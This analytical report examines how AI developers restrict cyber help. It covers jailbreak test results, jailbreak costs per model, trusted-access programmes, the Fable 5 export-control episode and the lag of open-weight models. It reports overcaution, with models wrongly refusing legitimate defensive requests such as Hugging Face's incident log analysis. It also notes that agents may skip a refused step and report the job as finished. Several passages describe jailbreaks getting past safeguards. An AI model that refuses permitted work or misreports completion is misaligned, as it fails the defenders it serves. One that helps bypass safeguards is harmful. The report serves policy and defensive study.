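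Developers can avoid some guesswork by grading what a request asks for instead of why someone sent it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes grading requests on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex the request is. Anthropic has used a simpler scheme to monitor Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's cyber evaluations, the scheme separates work with virtually no benign purpose, such as writing computer worms, from exploit development and from less risky dual-use work.

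Grading content makes a developer's policy more consistent, and a user can't change the grade by claiming good intentions. But grading doesn't help much when the water engineer asks which of 200 weaknesses to fix first. The answer would score high on both harm and benefit, so the developer would still have to decide whether the model should give it.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate leaves out

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures don't show how often an attacker would get past the public version of either model.

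*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI runs such tests. Other AI models wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI sent those prompts to Astra without the filters that protect the public version. Sol therefore started at a disadvantage, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training examples.

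Much of Sol's protection probably comes from filters outside the model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the public version of Sol, but without its filters, Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's requests. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and different definitions of success.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed after repeated attempts. If each attack had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attacks would succeed would be 51%. OpenAI runs a separate test in which attackers adapt over several turns, and a model passes only if it withstands every attack. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

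Outside testers sometimes find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

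The biggest omission is that a jailbreak test contains no legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would score 100%.

### Refusals of legitimate security work

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models wrongly refuse to help defenders. They collected 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was for legitimate defence, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

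The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a request's overall meaning than from particular words, so the models weren't just matching keywords.

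Models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which would be reasonable, since an attacker can easily make the same claims. But students may also have been more likely to mention permission when they were asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the claims and asking again, which lowered the rate to 13.7%. They describe doing this for requests the models had refused. If they didn't also retest the accepted requests, the rate could not have risen, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the claims caused the refusals.

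They also counted vague answers as refusals, and the three models they tested were all from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Those rates are a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

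Hugging Face could do this because its staff know how to run large models on their own machines. Few waterworks could switch so quickly during an intrusion. The company advised defenders to have a suitable model ready beforehand, which would also keep stolen passwords and other sensitive data on their own systems. It didn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

Yu and colleagues made a similar choice, picking DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for their penetration-testing trial partly to avoid frequent safety interruptions. Neither case measures how often defenders meet refusals, but in both, people with legitimate work chose a model partly because it was less likely to refuse.

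Refusals can be more disruptive when an agent is doing the work. A person can rephrase a refused question or ask a colleague, but an agent may stop halfway through securing a computer, or skip the refused step and report that the job is finished. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to security.

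### Judging the user

A developer that knows who is asking can rely less on the text of the request. Under trusted access, it gives vetted users cyber help that it refuses to others. Anthropic does this with two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

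OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters around it. Daybreak Red is for people who do advanced vulnerability research or authorised attacks, and gives them a model that OpenAI has trained specifically for that work. OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced help, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login.

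| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing Sol's filters made almost no difference here, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Blue makes more difference for ordinary defensive work. In a separate OpenAI test, it raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% for both Sol and Astra. The 57.3% also shows that approval didn't always end the refusals. OpenAI says security researchers had complained about persistent refusals from the earlier Red model.

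OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Only a small group of testers got the advanced capabilities at first, and Daybreak Blue users were to follow. This restriction is awkward for software maintainers. The PHP team spent two years on a flaw that became urgent only when someone proved it was exploitable, and a maintainer in that position would now need approval to get the proof from Astra.

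OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the programme's newest specialised model on 5 November. OpenAI trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

### What a verified identity proves

OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations from users that their work is authorised. Since 1 September it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

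These checks can establish that an account belongs to a particular engineer at a particular utility, but not that the engineer is honest or that the controller they're asking about belongs to the utility. A consultant may have permission to test one client's network but not another's, and verifying the consultant's identity doesn't show which. To check permission, a developer would need to know which systems the client owns, what the contract covers and when it expires.

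Even honest users can exceed their permission, as most participants with agents did in the trial by Yu and colleagues. GPT-6 Cyber's training is meant to reduce that problem, but it doesn't give the model a way to check whether the limits a user enters are the ones the system's owner agreed to.

OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities and use outside an approved scope among the threats it plans for. An intruder who takes over a security engineer's computer may also get the engineer's access to the model. A hardware key helps against someone who has only the password, but it helps less against someone who controls the computer while the engineer is logged in.

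Still, vetting can admit a group whose requests are much less likely to be malicious. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 was malicious, or 100 in a million. Suppose vetting admits the people who send half of the legitimate requests and, by mistake, the people who send two of the malicious ones. Only one request in 250,000 from the vetted group is then malicious. If the filter applies only to everyone else, it wrongly blocks about 5,000 requests instead of 9,999, but about three malicious requests get through instead of one.

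Two of those three come from people who have the less restricted model, so they could do more damage than someone who got past the public filter. But the developer has their names and records of what they did. That should be a stronger deterrent to an employee with a career to lose than to a foreign intelligence officer using a stolen account.

Developers can also restrict an account based on what they know about it. OpenAI applies a stricter version of Astra's rules to accounts it considers higher risk, one that blocks most of the dual-use help other users can get. It also monitors more of those users' activity, since someone can spread an attack over many harmless-looking conversations. But wrongly rating an account as higher risk is more serious than wrongly refusing a single request, because the rating affects everything the person asks afterwards.

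### Whether small utilities get in

Large organisations have the staff to apply for these programmes and use what they get. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through its arrangement with the company. Anthropic's Glasswing partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A small waterworks may have no computer security staff to fill in the application.

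OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. For a small utility with no engineers who can tell a model's real findings from its false alarms, the training and support may matter more than the subsidised access.

Utilities can also benefit indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which security companies build the models into products and services that their customers already use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the participants. One vetted company could then check the systems of hundreds of utilities without any of them having to apply for access. This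 seems the more promising route for small utilities, at least those that can afford a security contractor.

The number of small utilities that use the models, and the number that have repaired anything as a result, would be a better measure than the money OpenAI has committed of whether trusted access helps the defenders who most need it. If trusted access mainly reaches large companies, restrictions on the public versions could leave small utilities worse off than before.

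### Judging the release

Both filters and vetting can fail, so a developer or a government may hold back the whole model. This doesn't require anyone to guess a user's motives, but it also withholds everything else the model can do, including help with homework and medical research.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June, citing national security, Scientific American reports.

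The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality, the company suspended both models for everyone, including American defenders. This turned a rule about users into a restriction on the release.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the report's requests were ordinary defensive ones, and that no developer could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs.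 She had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software, and thought the government was repeating the mistake of those rules, which hindered defenders without stopping attackers. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, could spot the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous October. So the restriction did almost nothing to limit help with the tasks in the report, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere.

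Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test. The result doesn't show that Fable 5 was harmless in general. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. The government could reasonably have worried that the technique would unlock more of that ability than Amazon had found. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos.

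On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had suspended it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would hurt legitimate work, though she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block it.

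*Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary on the episode, gives the government some benefit of the doubt because it had time-sensitive information from a trusted company and reversed the order within three weeks. A short pause can be sensible while someone assesses how serious a jailbreak is. But whoever orders the pause should, as early as possible, compare the model with those already available, because restricting it can't protect anyone if attackers can get the same help from other models.

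Anthropic responded by proposing a common way to score jailbreaks. Its draft covered added capability, breadth and ease of use, as did the scale that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November. It also covered how easily others could discover the technique. Amazon's technique would apparently have scored very low on added capability, and that low score might have been enough to avoid the shutdown.

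The government also intervened in OpenAI's next release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step that shouldn't become the long-term default. Both companies wanted clearer rules for future releases.

### What a delay buys

The best argument for delaying a public release is that trusted organisations can use the model first to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. The commentary on Fable 5 suggests widening access in stages, from Glasswing partners to all security teams and eventually to the public, as companies repair the most important software. It argues that even an unrestricted Mythos would have been much less dangerous in the summer than in February, because defenders had fixed so much by then.

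Giving defenders early access works much better for browsers than for dams. If defenders got a model 60 days before everyone else and manufacturers issued every repair immediately, an office that installs updates within 14 days would have plenty of time. Among plants that can install them only during one shutdown a year, on a date unrelated to the model's release, about 16% would have that shutdown within the 60 days. The rest would still have the flaws when the public got the model. They could use the time to put barriers in front of the vulnerable equipment, but only if somebody told them which equipment that was.

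A developer can also use a delay to improve its safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse. This benefit doesn't depend on how quickly utilities install fixes, but it lasts only as long as the safeguards hold.

### Withholding a finding

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld specific research findings rather than a whole model. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government, and they restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

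Withholding a finding is in some ways easier than withholding a capability. The few people who know the finding can keep it secret without refusing anyone's request for help with something else. To withhold a capability, a developer has to decide which of the millions of tasks a model can help with should be blocked. The two companies are also withholding some capability by strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

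Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other cryptographers without putting anyone at immediate risk.

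The December weaknesses do affect cryptography in use, but defenders can act without knowing the details. The US government has already published post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics that even a quantum computer should not be able to break. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, and are moving their own systems to them by the first half of 2027. An organisation can switch to a published standard without revealing what is wrong with the old one, whereas in the PHP case attackers could tell from the repair where to look.

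But secrecy may not last. Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, so a third group could too, and anyone who reads the announcement knows there is something to find. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are counting on most organisations being able to switch before someone else succeeds.

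Outsiders also have to trust the companies' assessment that there is no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that three US agencies similarly saw no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December, but that one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some time away. Independent cryptographers can't tell whether that is the case without knowing more. The Rupture Brief worries more that two companies and the officials they consult now control knowledge that everyone's security depends on.

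Many of a utility's controllers accept commands without encryption, so a broken cipher would change little for them. But the connections technicians use to work from home usually rely on cryptography, as do the signatures that verify software updates. Without the names of the affected algorithms, engineers can't tell which of these to replace first. They can ask their suppliers about post-quantum versions, but some of the equipment will be too old to run them.

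## What one developer's restrictions achieve when other models are available

A developer can restrict only its own models. Someone whom Claude refuses can ask Grok instead, or download an open-weight model and run it where nobody is watching. Some critics conclude that one company's restrictions do nothing to attackers and merely get in the way of its honest customers. This substitution argument has three premises:

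1. An attacker who meets a refusal will try another model.
2. One of the other models is capable enough for the attack.
3. That model's safeguards are weak enough to defeat, or the attacker can remove them.

The second and third premises have to be true of the same model, because an attacker needs a model that is good at hacking and can also be jailbroken into helping.

FAR.AI accepts the first premise. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race after a refusal, over whether the attacker finds a vulnerable model before giving up, settling for something less severe or attracting the attention of security staff. Switching models is easy for people with some skill. The intruder at Monterrey used models from two companies, and Hugging Face's staff moved to an open-weight model during an incident.

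Attackers who give up are harder to count because they leave no attack to investigate. University of Edinburgh researchers found that the major chatbots' safeguards were significantly reducing harm by cybercriminals, which would be surprising if everyone the chatbots refused had gone elsewhere. The assumption that refused attackers go elsewhere is safer for determined attackers than for casual ones.

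### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July test, which ran the same attacks against four models, produced cost figures that bear on the third premise. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. With random search, the average cost per jailbreak was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the cyber area alone, it was $24 for Grok.

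FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated a lower limit on the cost of finding one. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks work, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. Using similar reasoning, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak by trying randomly chosen attacks, if one exists.

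The announcement says the $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information in every area tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counted any jailbreak that worked in at least one area and found none that was universal for Grok in biology.

An average also doesn't quite measure what an attacker would pay, because the attacker needs one jailbreak rather than 63, has to check that it works reliably, and gains little from ten versions of the same trick. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests. They also modelled one who skips the quick check and tests every candidate on the 103 requests. Both estimates allow for near-duplicates.

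| Model | Average cost, all areas | Cyber, with a quick check first | Cyber, testing every candidate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $581 | About $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the size of the gap varies. In cyber, the two strongest models cost at least 580 times as much as Grok by the simple average, and at least 69 times as much if the attacker checks candidates first.

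FAR.AI cautions that these figures assume the attacker already has its software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would actually spend. A few hundred dollars wouldn't deter anyone serious about attacking a dam. A criminal gang could afford even $14,000, though that figure is a minimum. GAO's staff got viable plans from ChatGPT and Claude without any special software, though they used earlier models.

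Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report so that they could correct errors and improve their security. Rohin Shah objected that jailbreaks differ in severity. That objection also applies to the prices, since a $581 jailbreak may not work on the request the attacker needs answered. Timm and colleagues argue that any universal jailbreak in such dangerous areas shows a need for better safeguards. Both points are right, but only Shah's helps determine how much an attacker gains by switching models.

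Other tests also found large differences between models. Cisco, which makes networking and security products, tested 15 closed models and found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Some attacks worked even on the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to resist 2% of single-message attacks and 11% of the longer ones, and GPT-5.4 failed to resist 3% and 25%. Attacks on one Grok model succeeded 45 percentage points less often with its reasoning mode on, so an attacker may be able to change a setting instead of switching models.

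These rankings go out of date quickly. By November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered newer models and reported that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Progress in one area also does not necessarily carry over to others. FAR.AI's expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in every other area they included at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

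The second premise is that the models that are easier to jailbreak are good enough at hacking, and none of these tests shows whether they are. On AISI's 32-step company network, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, followed by Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks were therefore built on the two that did best in AISI's test, and an attacker who settled for an easier model in July probably gave up some hacking ability.

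### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids the developer's filters and monitoring. Only the refusal training remains, and the attacker can often remove it easily. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so a mistake in releasing the model is permanent.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the 32-step network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

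The seven-month figure is based on fewer tests. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

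Other estimates are similar. Barry used an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to estimate a lag of 6-7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. For AI ability in general, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at only four months.

Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in other areas partly because American developers withhold so much hacking capability. The US government has accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits, since a model that refuses to write them produces no exploits for a rival to copy. If so, one developer's restrictions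 also make the substitutes worse at hacking, an effect missing from the substitution argument.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the latest closed models. On the most severe outcome in the exploit tests, it scored 0 out of 41, compared with 20 out of 41 for closed frontier models. It did better at longer operations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it could solve some long scenarios that no publicly evaluated model had solved by the end of 2025, though the best closed models were still much more reliable.

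By the end of the year, Moonshot had largely caught up with June's closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than most of AISI's earlier ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the lag behind closed models has stayed roughly the same, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

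One of the new ranges is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections. Kimi K3.1 Pro took it over in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference too small to be meaningful. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, but it ran Kimi as released and Kimi refused nothing.

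This is awkward for Moonshot, which had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model might have done even better without the reduction, or the reduction might have affected tasks that AISI didn't test. It may also be hard to remove hacking ability from a model while improving related skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes much more training than Kimi K3 had, aimed partly at coding and long multi-step work, which make up most of what a network attack requires.

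Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved every time. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, counting from OpenAI's Critical rating on 1 September. The NCSC also expects comparable open-weight models during 2027.

### What the lag means for an attacker

A lag in months doesn't show how much less an attacker can do. AISI's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, allow a rough conversion:

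ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can, and a seven-month lag means 2.8 times as long. If the closed model could reliably complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, the open-weight model would manage tasks of roughly three to four and a half hours. Lyptus Research puts both the lag and the doubling time at 5.7 months, which makes the closed model's tasks exactly twice as long.

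Measured as a ratio of task lengths, the gap may not have narrowed. If task lengths were doubling every eight months through most of 2025, as AISI then thought, the old lag of six to ten months meant that frontier models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could, a slightly smaller gap than today's. If task lengths were already doubling every 4.7 months, the ratio was 2.4 to 4.4. Open-weight developers now trail the frontier by fewer months, but the frontier may be moving faster, so the shorter lag is less alarming than it sounds.

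The calculation assumes steady progress, but progress jumped in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Adding seven months to the lag would raise the factor from 1.8–2.8 to 5–8. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI's trend comes from different tests, but it shows how much one model far ahead of the trend can change the estimate. AISI warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump, and by November one apparently had.

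Current lags are also hard to measure. If an open-weight model matches a closed one from five months ago, the last catch-up took five months, but the next could take more or less time. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to pass a given score often got lucky on the test, and that developers of closed models usually have more models in the tests, which can make their lead look longer.

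Whether a factor of two or three matters depends on the target. An attacker who wants to cross a well-defended network unnoticed may need the best model. But the group that US agencies link to Iran needed no exploit to reach American controllers, and only a decent password stopped the intruder at Monterrey. Against plants like those, models that anyone can download are probably capable enough already. In Frenos' test, the best foreign open-weight model wrote successful attack plans more often than three of the frontier models.

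The argument that attackers can simply switch to another model is therefore strongest for the easiest targets, which include many small utilities. Closed models still have a lead in developing new exploits and running long operations against hardened networks, so the argument is weakest there.

### What withholding can still achieve

If an open-weight model already gives the same help, refusing it mostly slows down legitimate users. The Fable 5 restriction was an example of this, since Haiku 4.5 could do what the government was worried about. But withholding can still hinder attackers in the months before a substitute exists, or when the available substitute is less convenient to use.

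AISI calls the lag a preparation window, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners from April, and an open-weight model matched its slightly stronger successor in November. The partners therefore had about seven months to look for flaws.

A competitor's closed model can shorten the delay that a restriction creates. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public that spring, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so some skilled attackers could probably have had similar help within weeks. Anthropic's restriction therefore delayed access by the full seven months only for people who couldn't get past OpenAI's safeguards. No cyber catastrophe followed, perhaps because those safeguards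 stopped enough people or because attackers lacked something other than a better model.

Withholding also makes attacks harder and more expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. An attacker can rent the hardware but has to know how to set it up. That is an obstacle for a novice who would otherwise type two sentences into a commercial agent. The obstacle is smaller if someone else offers the model as a service, and most people who use open-weight models don't run them at home.

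An attacker who uses a commercial service leaves the company with payment details, messages and a record of what the agent did. Anthropic could report on the users in Yemen who tried to build missiles only because they were using its service. Someone who spends days looking for a jailbreak also gives the company that long to notice. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented machines may leave some evidence with the hosting company, but one who uses their own machines leaves none with any developer.

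These benefits can conflict. If restrictions are so strict that attackers move to models they run themselves, investigators lose the records. A developer that mainly wants to catch attackers might prefer to answer some low-risk questions and watch the account. Answering would be hard to defend if the request were about a real dam, but reasonable if any downloaded model would give the same help.

### Using the time, and why plants may not manage it

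The window helps only if people use it to find and fix flaws. Somebody has to run the strong model on important software, check what it finds and tell the manufacturer, who has to write and test a repair. Then every operator has to learn of the repair and install it, or block access to the flaw until they can. AISI repeats the NCSC's advice to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

If a repair is ready on the first day of the window, a plant that shuts down once a year has a 33% chance of a shutdown in which to install it during a four-month window, and a 58% chance during a seven-month one. If the repair takes 71 days, as the PHP repair did, the chances drop to about 14% and 39%. With that delay, most such plants would still have the flaw when an open-weight model could help someone exploit it.

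The next closed model then opens another window before the plant has dealt with the last one, so a utility that relies on patching can't catch up, however long each window seems.

Plants could make better use of the time by doing work that doesn't require a shutdown. An operator can restrict access to controllers, replace weak passwords and practise running the plant by hand. None of this depends on knowing which flaws the next model will find, and most of it will stay useful after that model arrives. But small waterworks often have no staff to do this work. Without money or outside help, they may gain almost nothing from a six-month delay.

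Developers and governments could therefore judge a restriction partly by what defenders do while it lasts. Withholding a model for six months would be easy to justify if contractors spent that time securing hundreds of exposed waterworks. Without that work, the restriction would mostly postpone the problem.

### FAR.AI's minimum standard

To address uneven safeguards, FAR.AI proposes a shared minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 defines a set of common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. A model meets the standard if none of the known or easily discoverable combinations reliably gets it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet it with defences that competitors have already published and deployed. Failing the standard shows that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but a model can meet it and still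 be insecure.

A simple example shows why a shared minimum standard for safeguards could achieve more than one careful company's restrictions. Suppose there are four equally capable AI models, attackers try them in random order, and one attacker in five gives up after each refusal. Well-defended models always refuse, and the others always help.

| Well-defended models | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|
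| 0 of 4 | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 95% |
| 2 of 4 | 87% |
| 3 of 4 | 74% |
| 4 of 4 | 0% |

The first three developers to improve their safeguards together stop about a quarter of the attackers, and the last one stops the rest. Each of the first three could reasonably object that its spending achieves little, but if they all act on that objection, nobody improves their safeguards. In this sense, attackers' ability to switch models is a better argument for common rules than for giving up on safeguards.

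FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, use it to decide which models to test more thoroughly, or take it as a starting point for international agreements. Purchasing rules are the mildest option, because they bind only companies that want government customers. A law could also bind the others, and voluntary effort seems not to have been enough, given the gap between Grok and Claude.

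There are good objections to making the standard binding. Like other jailbreak tests, it doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a government that adopted it would also need a test of legitimate requests, like the ones Campbell and colleagues collected, and a limit on how many a model may refuse. Developers could also train their models to pass the test without making them much safer. FAR.AI can make that harder by testing new combinations of its building blocks, since it has tried only 1,500 of more than 100 million. A law that names particular techniques would also soon be out of date, so it would have to leave the details to a body that can revise them every few months.

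FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of work, though the methods are now public. A large company has the resources to copy them, but a small developer might find it easier to leave the market, or to publish its model's parameters and stop offering the service.

### Limits on open release

That last possibility shows the biggest gap in any standard for hosted models. A single capable open-weight model would keep the bottom row of the table from ever reaching zero. The filters and monitoring that help a model pass FAR.AI's test can't be enforced once its weights are published, so applying the same requirement to open-weight models would amount to banning the release of capable ones.

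The case for a limit is that release is irreversible. Anthropic could retrain a classifier when Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody can do the same for every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If evaluators discover next year that a published model can attack water systems, the only remaining option will be to protect those systems.

Open-weight models also have benefits, according to AISI. People can run them privately, adapt them and study them, and no company can change or withdraw them. Privacy matters for a utility's security, because asking a hosted model about weak controllers means sending another company a list of them.

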